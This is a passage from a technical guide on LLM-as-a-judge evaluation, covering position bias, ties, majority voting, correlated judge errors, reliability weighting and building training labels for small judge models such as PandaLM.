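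Averaging the log-odds is exact in theory, but it requires the judge's probabilities to be accurate even when they are close to 0 or 1, and they may not be. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that compared search results, found that on about 75% of the pairs where swapping reversed the preference, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.99 when A comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. The average probability is 0.52, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.70. The two results differ only because the judge was 99% confident in one order and 95% confident in the other, and an overconfident judge is unlikely to estimate that gap well. Averaging probabilities is safer unless the evaluator has checked the judge's probabilities against repeated calls.

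Asking again works only if the new calls also cover both orders. One extra call with A first would choose A 80% of the time, which would reintroduce the position bias. In the example, the judge would need an average of 2.4 rounds, or about five calls, before both verdicts agreed. The agreed verdicts would follow the same 69% to 31% split as the consistent pairs, so repeating until the verdicts agree also overstates A's win rate. A judge that gives the same verdicts on every repeat would never settle the conflict, so the evaluator has to limit the number of rounds.

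### Labels for a win rate and labels for training

A win rate should count every pair. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define it as the average probability that one chatbot's answer beats another's. They prove that any measure that respects both the preferences and how often each question and answer occurs must be this average or the average of an increasing function of that probability.

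Discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts breaks the second condition because it changes the mix of questions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, verdicts were consistent about twice as often in mathematics as in writing. Discarding conflicts at these rates would therefore turn a collection split evenly between the two subjects into one that is about two-thirds mathematics.

With plain verdicts, the best rule for a win rate is to give each side half a win when the two orders disagree. With trustworthy probabilities, the evaluator can average the log-odds over the two orders of each pair, convert the result back to a probability, and average these probabilities over all pairs. Averaging log-odds over all pairs as well would let a few very lopsided pairs dominate the result.

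For training, each label should be right, even if the labels together no longer give an accurate win rate, because the small judge learns from individual labels. Discarding conflicts helps with this. In the example, 69% of the consistent labels favor the answer that the teacher rates higher, compared with 58% of labels from single calls in random order. PandaLM, an early small judge, was trained on data from which conflicting pairs had been removed. However, most of the pairs lost this way are close ones, and the small judge will also have to decide close pairs when it is in use.

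Recording a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict keeps these pairs, but it can train the small judge to call a tie wherever the teacher's position bias was stronger than its preference. Picking a winner at random is worse, because it trains the small judge on noise.

Soft labels are the best choice for training if the teacher's probabilities are reliable. Otherwise, the evaluator can keep the winners and ties on which both orders agree, ask the teacher again about pairs where the verdicts conflict, and drop those that still conflict. The evaluator should save both original verdicts so that another rule can be applied later without paying for the calls again. Showing the small judge each training pair in both orders is a separate step and cannot correct a wrong label.

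### What an "equal" option changes

A judge that can declare a tie no longer has to fall back on position when it sees no difference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) tested whether allowing ties solves the problem. Four LLMs each summarised 200 Guardian science articles to about a tenth of their length. This gave six pairs of summaries per article, or 1,200 in all, and four judges compared every pair in both orders. The researchers ran the test with the article before the summaries and again with the article after them. In each layout, they first forced the judges to choose and then allowed the verdict "Equal".

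| Judge and place of the article | Forced choice: reversal | With "Equal": same winner twice | Reversal | "Equal" once | "Equal" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28.0% | 57.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 45.9% | 57.1% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27.1% | 48.2% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 48.6% | 37.9% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
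| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25.2% | 53.3% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 23.7% | 65.8% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53.2% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 32.7% | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under forced choice, the favoured position was usually the one next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52.3% of pairs and the second on 1.0%. With the article last, it chose the first in both orders on 7.2% and the second on 25.5%. The sign of *b* can therefore depend on the prompt's layout, so the evaluator has to use the same layout in both calls.

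The "Equal" option reduced reversals in seven of the eight settings, but total conflicts rose in six, because judges often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but its conflicts rose to 39.2%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" for only one pair, but adding the option still raised its reversals from 53.2% to 69.8% when the article came first. The extra option had changed how it chose between the summaries. The rise was probably not due to chance, because only about 4% of its verdicts changed when the researchers repeated identical calls, although they ran this check only with the article last.

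A more elaborate method worked better. The judge first analyzed each summary in writing without naming a winner, then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could answer "Equal" on each. Conflicts fell by 44% to 65% relative to the same four comparisons without the analysis or the "Equal" option. However, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and agreed on a winner in only 9% to 29%, although the prompt told them to use ties sparingly. A judge can therefore have high swap consistency because it often calls ties instead of picking a winner. The study had no human labels, so it could not test whether the ties were right.

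### True ties and conflicts recorded as ties

If an answer has to win in both orders to count as the winner, the last three columns of the table all become ties. For GPT-5-mini with the article last, those columns make up 62% of pairs, but the judge called a tie in both orders on only 4.9%. About 12 of every 13 tie labels would therefore come from pairs where the two verdicts conflict.

The study also measured how similar the summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Pairs that the judge called "Equal" in both orders averaged 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs where it picked a winner each time. When the judge was forced to choose, pairs whose verdict reversed with the order were barely more similar than consistent ones (0.876 against 0.868). A tie in both orders is therefore better evidence than a reversal that two summaries are similar, although similar summaries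 can still differ in quality.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* supports treating a reversal as a tie. It used school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, so the size of the difference between any two was known. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the same text in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Most of its reversals were therefore on pairs that the teachers also found close.

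The weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 46% of the quarter of pairs that people ranked furthest apart. Labeling the other pairs in that quarter as ties would be wrong, because people saw a large difference between the texts. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Counting a conflict as half a win for each text can therefore produce a good ranking, even from a judge whose conflicts would make poor training labels.

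Even a tie that the judge chooses itself can be wrong. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested judges on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer on 91 of them. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie in at least one order on 42% of the pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%. People agreed with only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in 2% of its verdicts and chose a tie in almost all the others.

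The amount of reasoning can also affect how often a judge declares a tie. In the summary study, GPT-OSS-120b returned "Equal" on 12.7% of calls at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.3% at its highest, with one run at each setting. An evaluator should therefore fix the prompt and the reasoning setting before labelling, store conflicts separately from ties, and have people check a sample of each.

### What swapping cannot fix

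A preference for length or style moves with the answer, so swapping the order does not cancel it. Liu and colleagues' model has separate terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family, and both change sign in a swap, just as the lead in quality does. Suppose the starch answer about bread deserves a lead of 0.4 in log-odds, but the judge adds 0.6 to the other answer for its extra tips. Averaging the log-odds over both orders then puts the other answer ahead by 0.2, even though it is wrong about the main cause.

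The offset can also vary from pair to pair. Averaging the log-odds still recovers each lead, but averaging probabilities or counting half-wins shrinks some leads more than others. Suppose A leads by 1 on half the questions, where *b* is 3, and B leads by 0.5 on the other half, where there is no position bias. Without position bias, A would win 55% overall, but with averaged probabilities it wins only 46%. Averaging probabilities therefore puts B ahead overall, even though it favors the correct chatbot on every question.

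The offset can also depend on which answer comes first, for example if the judge gives citations more weight in the first answer than in the second. If the offset is *b*₁ with A first and *b*₂ with B first, averaging the log-odds gives A's lead plus (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2. This extra term cannot be distinguished from a real difference in quality from two calls alone.

Finally, the judge can be wrong in both orders. In the worked example, 31% of the consistent verdicts favour the weaker answer. The judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reversed their preference on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, every judge was right more than 85% of the time, but even the best was wrong on about 7%.

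Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 calls. Since there were only two calls per question, GPT-4 must have failed in both orders on at least four questions. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

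## Repeating the question and taking a majority vote

A position swap uses one call in each order, but an LLM can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, because it samples each word at random from the likely ones. An evaluator can reduce the effect of this randomness by taking a majority vote, which means calling the judge several times and recording the most frequent verdict.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts did. The order of the answers was shuffled between calls, so some of this variation may come from position bias.

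### Where the votes come from

Votes can come from one judge with one prompt, one judge with several prompts, or several judges. Repeating one prompt averages out only the sampling noise. Varying the wording also averages out the effect of any particular phrasing, which can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared three prompts and found that the same judge ranked first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

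Correcting a mistake that one model makes under every wording requires a different model. Even the two OpenAI judges reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 pairs.

The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated calls mostly produce the same output. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But stable verdicts can be less accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority of three sampled runs agreed with people more often than a single run did on average, and that switching sampling off lowered accuracy. An evaluator who plans to vote should therefore keep the temperature above 0.

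### Voting over both orders

With *k* calls in each order, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the model version, prompt and temperature. Make *k* calls with answer A first and *k* with answer B first, each in a new conversation, for 2*k* calls in total.
2. Extract each verdict and map its position back to an answer.
3. If an output has no readable verdict, repeat the call in the same order, up to a fixed limit. After that, record the vote as missing.
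4. Work out the shares of A, B and tie among the readable verdicts in each order, then average the two orders.
5. Record the outcome with the largest share. If two outcomes are level, add one call in each order, again up to a limit, and then apply the rule chosen for conflicts between two calls.
6. Save every verdict with its order.

An output that is missing because of a technical fault should not be counted as a tie, because a tie is a verdict on the answers. Some researchers replace unreadable outputs with random verdicts. This is harmless in a study of judge accuracy if failures are rare, but it adds wrong labels to a training set. If most of the calls with the answers in one order fail, the evaluator should set the pair aside.

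The fourth step pools the votes before choosing a winner, which makes a large difference when the judge has a position bias. The judge in the previous section's example chose A 80% of the time when A came first and 35% of the time when it came second. With one call in each order, the two verdicts conflict 59% of the time. With three calls in each order, A leads the pooled vote 48% of the time, B leads 18% of the time, and they tie the remaining third of the time.

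If the evaluator instead took a majority within each order and then compared the two winners, they would conflict 67% of the time. More calls would make conflicts more frequent, because each order has a stable majority for a different answer. With enough calls, the pooled count settles on A, because A's average share across the two orders is 58%.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that when there are two possible verdicts and a coin toss breaks tied votes, an even number of votes is only as accurate as the odd number just below it. Six votes are therefore only as accurate as five if the judge has no position bias. The sixth is still worth collecting because it lets the judge see the two responses in each order equally often.

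### When more votes help

Suppose every call picks the right answer with probability *p*, independently of the other calls, and that the judge cannot call a tie. For an odd number of votes *n*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* votes are right. For five votes at 70% accuracy, the terms for three, four and five right votes are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. As *n* grows, *P* approaches 100% for any *p* above one half, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem after the French mathematician who published it in 1785.

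The theorem also implies that if *p* is below one half, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. A judge with an average accuracy of 70% may be right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% on the rest. The table compares this judge with one that is right 70% of the time on every pair.

| Votes | All pairs equally hard (70%) | Easier pairs (80%) | Hard pairs (40%) | Easier and hard pairs together |
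|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 99% | 25% | 80% |
| 21 | 97% | 99.9% | 17% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

At first, voting improves accuracy on the easier pairs by more than it reduces accuracy on the hard ones. After about eleven votes, accuracy on the easier pairs improves little, while accuracy on the hard pairs keeps falling. With unlimited votes, the judge gets every hard pair wrong every time instead of only occasionally.

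*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with yes-or-no questions about whether an AI agent's work met a stated requirement. On coding tasks, GPT-OSS-120B answered 19.8% of the questions wrongly in most of nine calls. On these questions, single votes were right 10.5% of the time, three-vote majorities 6.5% and five-vote majorities 4.4%. Nine-vote majorities were never right, because the group included only questions that most of the nine calls got wrong, but the decline from one vote to five shows how quickly voting makes the errors consistent. The model's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, then fell to 3.6 points below its single-vote score with nine.

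On the coding tasks, the other five models in the test gained 0.4 to 3.3 points from three votes and 0.6 to 4.0 from nine. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points from any number of votes. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes.

*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for judgments made in both orders. Three rounds of such judgments raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five rounds did worse than three.

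*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends more votes. On average, it took eleven to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. But this measures how many votes it takes to find the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Three votes were enough for the 14 most stable pairs, while 50 were too few for the other 15. It therefore takes fewer calls to start with one or two in each order and add more only where the verdicts differ.

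An evaluator can check whether voting will help before adopting it. Liu's method calls the judge twice on each pair in a sample with known answers. If exactly one call is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a majority vote of three calls must be more accurate than a single call, apart from sampling error in the measured rates. The judge in the table meets this condition, with exactly one call right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 12%.

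The same two rates put the accuracy of a majority of three votes between 73.6% and 78.7%, and the true figure is 76.0%. With unlimited votes, the accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 100%. Two calls per pair can therefore be enough to justify adding a third vote, but they give little indication of whether a hundredth would help.

### An early test on 80 questions

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to combine repeated calls to the judge with swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored two answers to each of 80 questions from the benchmark for Vicuna, an open chatbot. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring answer won.

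They first counted how often swapping the answers changed the result:

| Judge | Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37 of 80 (46.3%) | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | 66 of 80 (82.5%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4, as the judge, tended to pick the first answer.

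Three of the researchers then independently labelled all 80 pairs of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT answers as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority label became the reference. The annotators matched it on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of pairs. These figures slightly overstate their agreement, because each annotator's own labels helped determine the reference.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
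|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then an explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, then scores | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in one order | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of pairs | 73.8% | 71.3% |

Repetition accounts for just over half of GPT-4's rise from 52.7% to 60.9%. Going from one sample to six added 4.4 points, and asking for the explanation first added the other 3.8. The researchers averaged scores instead of counting votes, so a sample with a wide gap between its scores had more influence than a sample with a narrow one.

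Splitting the six samples between the two orders added another 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, which is one or two more correct results on 80 pairs. The arithmetic of position bias is therefore a stronger reason to balance the orders than this comparison is.

For the last row, Wang and colleagues needed a way to choose which pairs people should decide. They turned each sample's two scores into a win, a tie or a loss and calculated the entropy of the results:

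entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of samples with each result. With logarithms to base 2, six identical results give 0, a 5–1 split gives 0.65, a 3–3 split gives 1, and two of each result give 1.58, the maximum. The researchers sent the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy, 16 in all, to people.

The 16 pairs appear to have received the reference labels themselves, which would make them correct by definition. GPT-4's total rose from 50 correct pairs to 59, so it must have been wrong on about nine of the 16, compared with 30 of all 80. The pairs selected by entropy therefore had a higher error rate than average, but about 21 errors remained. A pair on which the judge makes the same mistake six times has an entropy of zero and is never sent to a person. An evaluator should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous pairs.

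### Correlated errors

Votes from different models can correct a consistent mistake only if the other models do not share it. The standard measure is the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs. When *n* votes have the same variance σ² and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

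Independent votes would give σ²/*n*. The correlated votes are therefore worth

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine votes at ρ = 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8. However many votes the evaluator adds, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

The formula also applies to repeated calls to one judge. Each call samples its words independently, but all the calls are about the same pair, and some pairs are harder than others. For the judge that is right on 80% or 40% of calls depending on the pair, the correlation between calls is 0.14, so five votes are equivalent to 3.2 independent votes.

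*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. In three tests, the models judged the logical relation between short texts, and each item had labels from 100 people. The fourth used pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

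| Test | Mean error correlation | Nine votes are worth | Majority vote accuracy | Expected accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (pairs) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Equally accurate but independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the correlation, but asking for reasoning before the verdict raised it to 0.46.

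The RewardBench figure is the most relevant to chatbot evaluation, but it may be too high for an evaluator who swaps positions. All nine judges leaned towards the first answer, and a shared position bias can produce shared errors. The comparison with the best single judge also favours that judge, because identifying it takes human labels.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shop products, found a similar correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the panel beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a model from another family added more than a new prompt did. Kohli found a smaller family effect, and the three most correlated pairs of judges on MNLI came from different companies. Choosing judges from several companies helps but does not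 guarantee independence.

In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of five judges was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, though some of that overlap would occur by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLMs 84 items that a specialised judging model had got wrong with high confidence. The LLMs repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with 121 expected by chance. But the human raters had been unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items, so some of the shared errors were on items where people also disagreed.

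Peng and colleagues found much less overlap. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, the correlation is roughly 0.2, and three judges are about as useful as two independent ones. These models were newer than Kohli's, and Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that depended on taste. Comparing two chat answers depends on taste far more, so an evaluator should measure the correlation on a few hundred human-labeled pairs before paying for a panel.

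Shared errors can also favour particular chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If all the judges on a panel have the same misconception about why bread goes stale, their vote will favour the chatbot that shares it.

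### Panels of smaller models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked whether several cheap judges could replace an expensive one. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of three models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5.

In one set of tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. Cohen's kappa with human verdicts was as follows:

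| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three collections, but so did Haiku alone. The panel's kappa was 0.014 higher than its best member's on the first collection, 0.004 higher on the second, and 0.006 lower on the third. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline with this prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

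The pairwise test used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three judges compared each chatbot's answers with those of a GPT-4 model on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the scores because the judges often failed to produce a majority. The panel's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best individual judges and 0.817 for GPT-4 as a judge. The ranking included only a handful of chatbots, so a few changes in position could account for the gap.

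The panel had clearer advantages in price and in how evenly it treated the chatbots. It cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time. On multi-step HotpotQA questions, the gap between the panel's scores and people's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across chatbots, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A judge's preference for its own answers has less effect when that judge has one vote in three.

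Verga and colleagues compared the panel mainly with GPT-4, while Kohli compared panels with their best member, so their results do not conflict. A panel is useful when the evaluator doesn't know which judge is best or when the chatbots under test include models from the judges' own families. If the evaluator has enough human labels to identify a clearly better judge, they can use that judge alone.

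### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote counts a good judge's vote the same as a poor judge's. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors and no ties. The majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weak judges can outvote the strong one. The best rule weights each judge's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's accuracy. The strong judge gets 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the strong judge always decides and accuracy is 90%. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker judges together outweigh the stronger one, so the weighted vote gives the same result as a plain majority.

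These weights require known accuracies. Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them without any correct labels in 1979. Their model gives each judge a table with the probability of each verdict for each possible true label. The calculation starts with provisional labels, which can come from a majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each judge's table by comparing its verdicts with the provisional labels.
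2. Recalculate the probability of each label for every pair, giving more weight to verdicts from judges whose tables show fewer errors.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the tables can also show whether a judge calls too many ties.

The method infers a judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and gives more reliable judges more weight. This makes sense if the judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges of unequal quality and found that learned weights beat a plain majority. When judges share errors, however, they can agree often without being accurate. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene weighting scored 1.3 points below a plain majority on MNLI and 0.8 points above it on AlphaNLI, and made almost no difference on the other two datasets.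 Even weights based on the judges' true accuracy gained at most 0.2 points.

For the same reason, an evaluator should not count five calls to one model as five judges. The model's consistency would look like reliability, and the model would outvote the other judges. The evaluator should combine each judge's calls into a single vote before combining votes across judges.

The tables also need data, because with three possible verdicts each judge has six probabilities to estimate. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested Dawid–Skene on 100 random panels of five judges that rated summaries, chat responses and translations. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene correlated less well with human ratings than the plain average did on all three collections. With all the items, from 360 to 19,725 per collection, its correlation was higher on all three, but by no more than 0.018.

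Ahn's own method needs fewer numbers because it uses the order of the rating scale. It beat the plain average on every collection, by 0.005 to 0.027. According to the theory behind it, the number of items needed to beat an average falls with the square of the variation in the judges' reliability, so doubling that variation cuts the number of items needed to a quarter. A version for pairwise verdicts also did slightly better than unweighted pooling, but Ahn derived those verdicts from the ratings instead of asking the judges to compare answers.

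Weighting is therefore worth trying when the judges clearly differ in quality, their errors are not too similar and there are at least several hundred pairs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that methods using more detailed patterns of agreement outperform both a majority vote and Dawid–Skene. But detecting a bias that all the judges share requires human labels, because the judges' agreement doesn't reveal it.

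Cai and colleagues show how to make better use of a few human labels. Their method scores the items being compared according to each of 21 judges, then finds the main directions in which those scores vary. It uses people's comparisons only to estimate where the human scores lie along these directions, which takes far fewer votes than scoring every item from scratch. If human preferences lie outside the directions, the method can put more weight on the human votes. But it produces scores for ranking, so it does not replace the labels on individual pairs.

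### When to keep the vote shares

If four of six votes favour A, one favours B and one is a tie, the evaluator can record "A wins" or keep the shares as a soft label of 67%, 17% and 17%. Recording only the winner makes this pair look the same as one that A won 6–0. Shares are most useful when many pairs are close and the teacher's own probabilities are unavailable. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, two items with the same vote split get the same entropy even if the model's probabilities differ, so reliable probabilities carry more information than a few votes.

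A few calls give only a rough estimate of how often the judge prefers one response. A 4–2 split is compatible with a true share from about 30% to 90%. This imprecision matters less in a large training set, where errors in both directions largely cancel, than in a decision about a single pair.

The interpretation of a 3–3 split depends on how the votes fall across the two answer orders. If both answers won some votes in each order, the teacher's preference between them is probably weak, and an even soft label is reasonable. If the answer shown first won all six calls, position determined the verdicts and the split gives almost no information about the answers' quality. The evaluator should leave such a pair out.

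Vote shares also do not measure the chance that a label is right. On Kohli's MNLI items, a 9–0 vote was right 91% of the time. With a sample of human labels, the evaluator can count how often the majority matches the human label in 6–0, 5–1 and 4–2 splits, and use those rates instead of the raw shares. Panel votes need this correction most, because when judges are correlated, their vote shares overstate how likely the label is to be right.

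Keeping only the majority verdict is enough when nearly all votes agree, or when the small judge also has to learn a written explanation, which should support one verdict. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the majority verdict in *SRR-Judge* to train a judge that rates the steps of a web-search agent from 1 to 5 and explains its ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each step five times, and the majority rating became the label. The explanation came from a randomly chosen run that gave this rating. The researchers then removed search attempts whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was correct. The trained judge, with 32 billion parameters, predicted whether answers were correct better than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 did. The researchers credit the filtering and the training, but they did not measure the vote's effect separately.

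To estimate a win rate, the evaluator should average the share of calls that A wins on each question instead of taking majority votes. If A has a 60% chance of winning each call on every question, the shares average about 60%, but majority votes over many calls would give A a win rate of nearly 100%. When there are plenty of questions, one call on each of many pairs, with the two answers in random order, also gives a more precise win rate than the same number of calls repeated on a few pairs.

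## Building the training set

A training set for a small judge contains pairs of answers, each with the teacher's label. The evaluator must choose the questions, the chatbots that answer them, how close the two answers should be and how many pairs to label, and must also decide whether to keep the teacher's explanations and how to handle ties and conflicts. PandaLM, one of the first small judges, is a useful example.

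### PandaLM

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, wanted a judge that could run on their own machines and pick the best of many versions of a chatbot. They took their questions from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford. The answers came from five open models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia), which the researchers had first trained on the Alpaca data with the same settings. Because the questions were in the models' training data, the answers may have been better than they would be on new questions.

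The teacher, GPT-3.5, gave a verdict, a short explanation and its own reference answer for each pair of responses. The researchers removed invalid outputs and every pair whose verdict changed when the responses swapped positions, which left 300,000 samples.

The researchers then trained LLaMA-7B to reproduce GPT-3.5's whole output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They made two passes through the data with the AdamW optimizer. The learning rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 3% of training and then fell along a cosine curve. Eight A100 graphics processors each handled two samples at a time and combined eight such steps into one update, so each update used 128 samples. The whole run took about 4,700 updates. The researchers cut off inputs at 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many pairs of chatbot answers today. They also trained a 70-billion-parameter version.

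For the test, the same five chatbots answered questions from a different collection, and three people labelled each pair of answers. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded conflicting verdicts as ties.

| Judge | Labels matching people's, out of 999 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the teacher) | 629 | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 664 | 66.5% |
| PandaLM-7B | 592 | 59.3% |
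| PandaLM-70B | 668 | 66.9% |

PandaLM-7B came within four points of its teacher. PandaLM-70B judged four more pairs correctly than GPT-4, which is too small a difference to rank them. Wang, Yu and colleagues credit much of the larger model's result to removing noisy labels, but this comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of model size.

Many of GPT-4's and PandaLM-7B's errors were ties on pairs where people picked a winner. People called 105 ties, while GPT-4 ended up with 330 and PandaLM-7B with 297, so at least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors and at least 192 of PandaLM-7B's 407 were of this kind.

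Even so, PandaLM-7B was useful for its original purpose of choosing training settings. It selected from 80 combinations for each of the five chatbots. On 170 questions, people preferred the chatbot with the selected settings 79.8 times on average and the one with Alpaca's standard settings 25.2 times.

The human test set originally had about 2,500 pairs. The researchers dropped those on which annotators strongly disagreed, saying they required specialist knowledge, and kept about 1,000. This raises every judge's score. People tend to disagree on close pairs, where judges also make more mistakes, and the label on a split pair depends partly on who voted. If PandaLM-70B matched the human label on 45% of the dropped pairs, its accuracy would be 54% on the full set, compared with 67% on the kept pairs. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) cites earlier research that found the same inflation in classifiers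 tested on high-agreement data.

The filter is also why the annotators' kappa was so high, at 0.85 to 0.88. The researchers suggest 0.85 as a benchmark for judges, but they had selected the pairs to keep agreement above that level.

### Questions and chatbots

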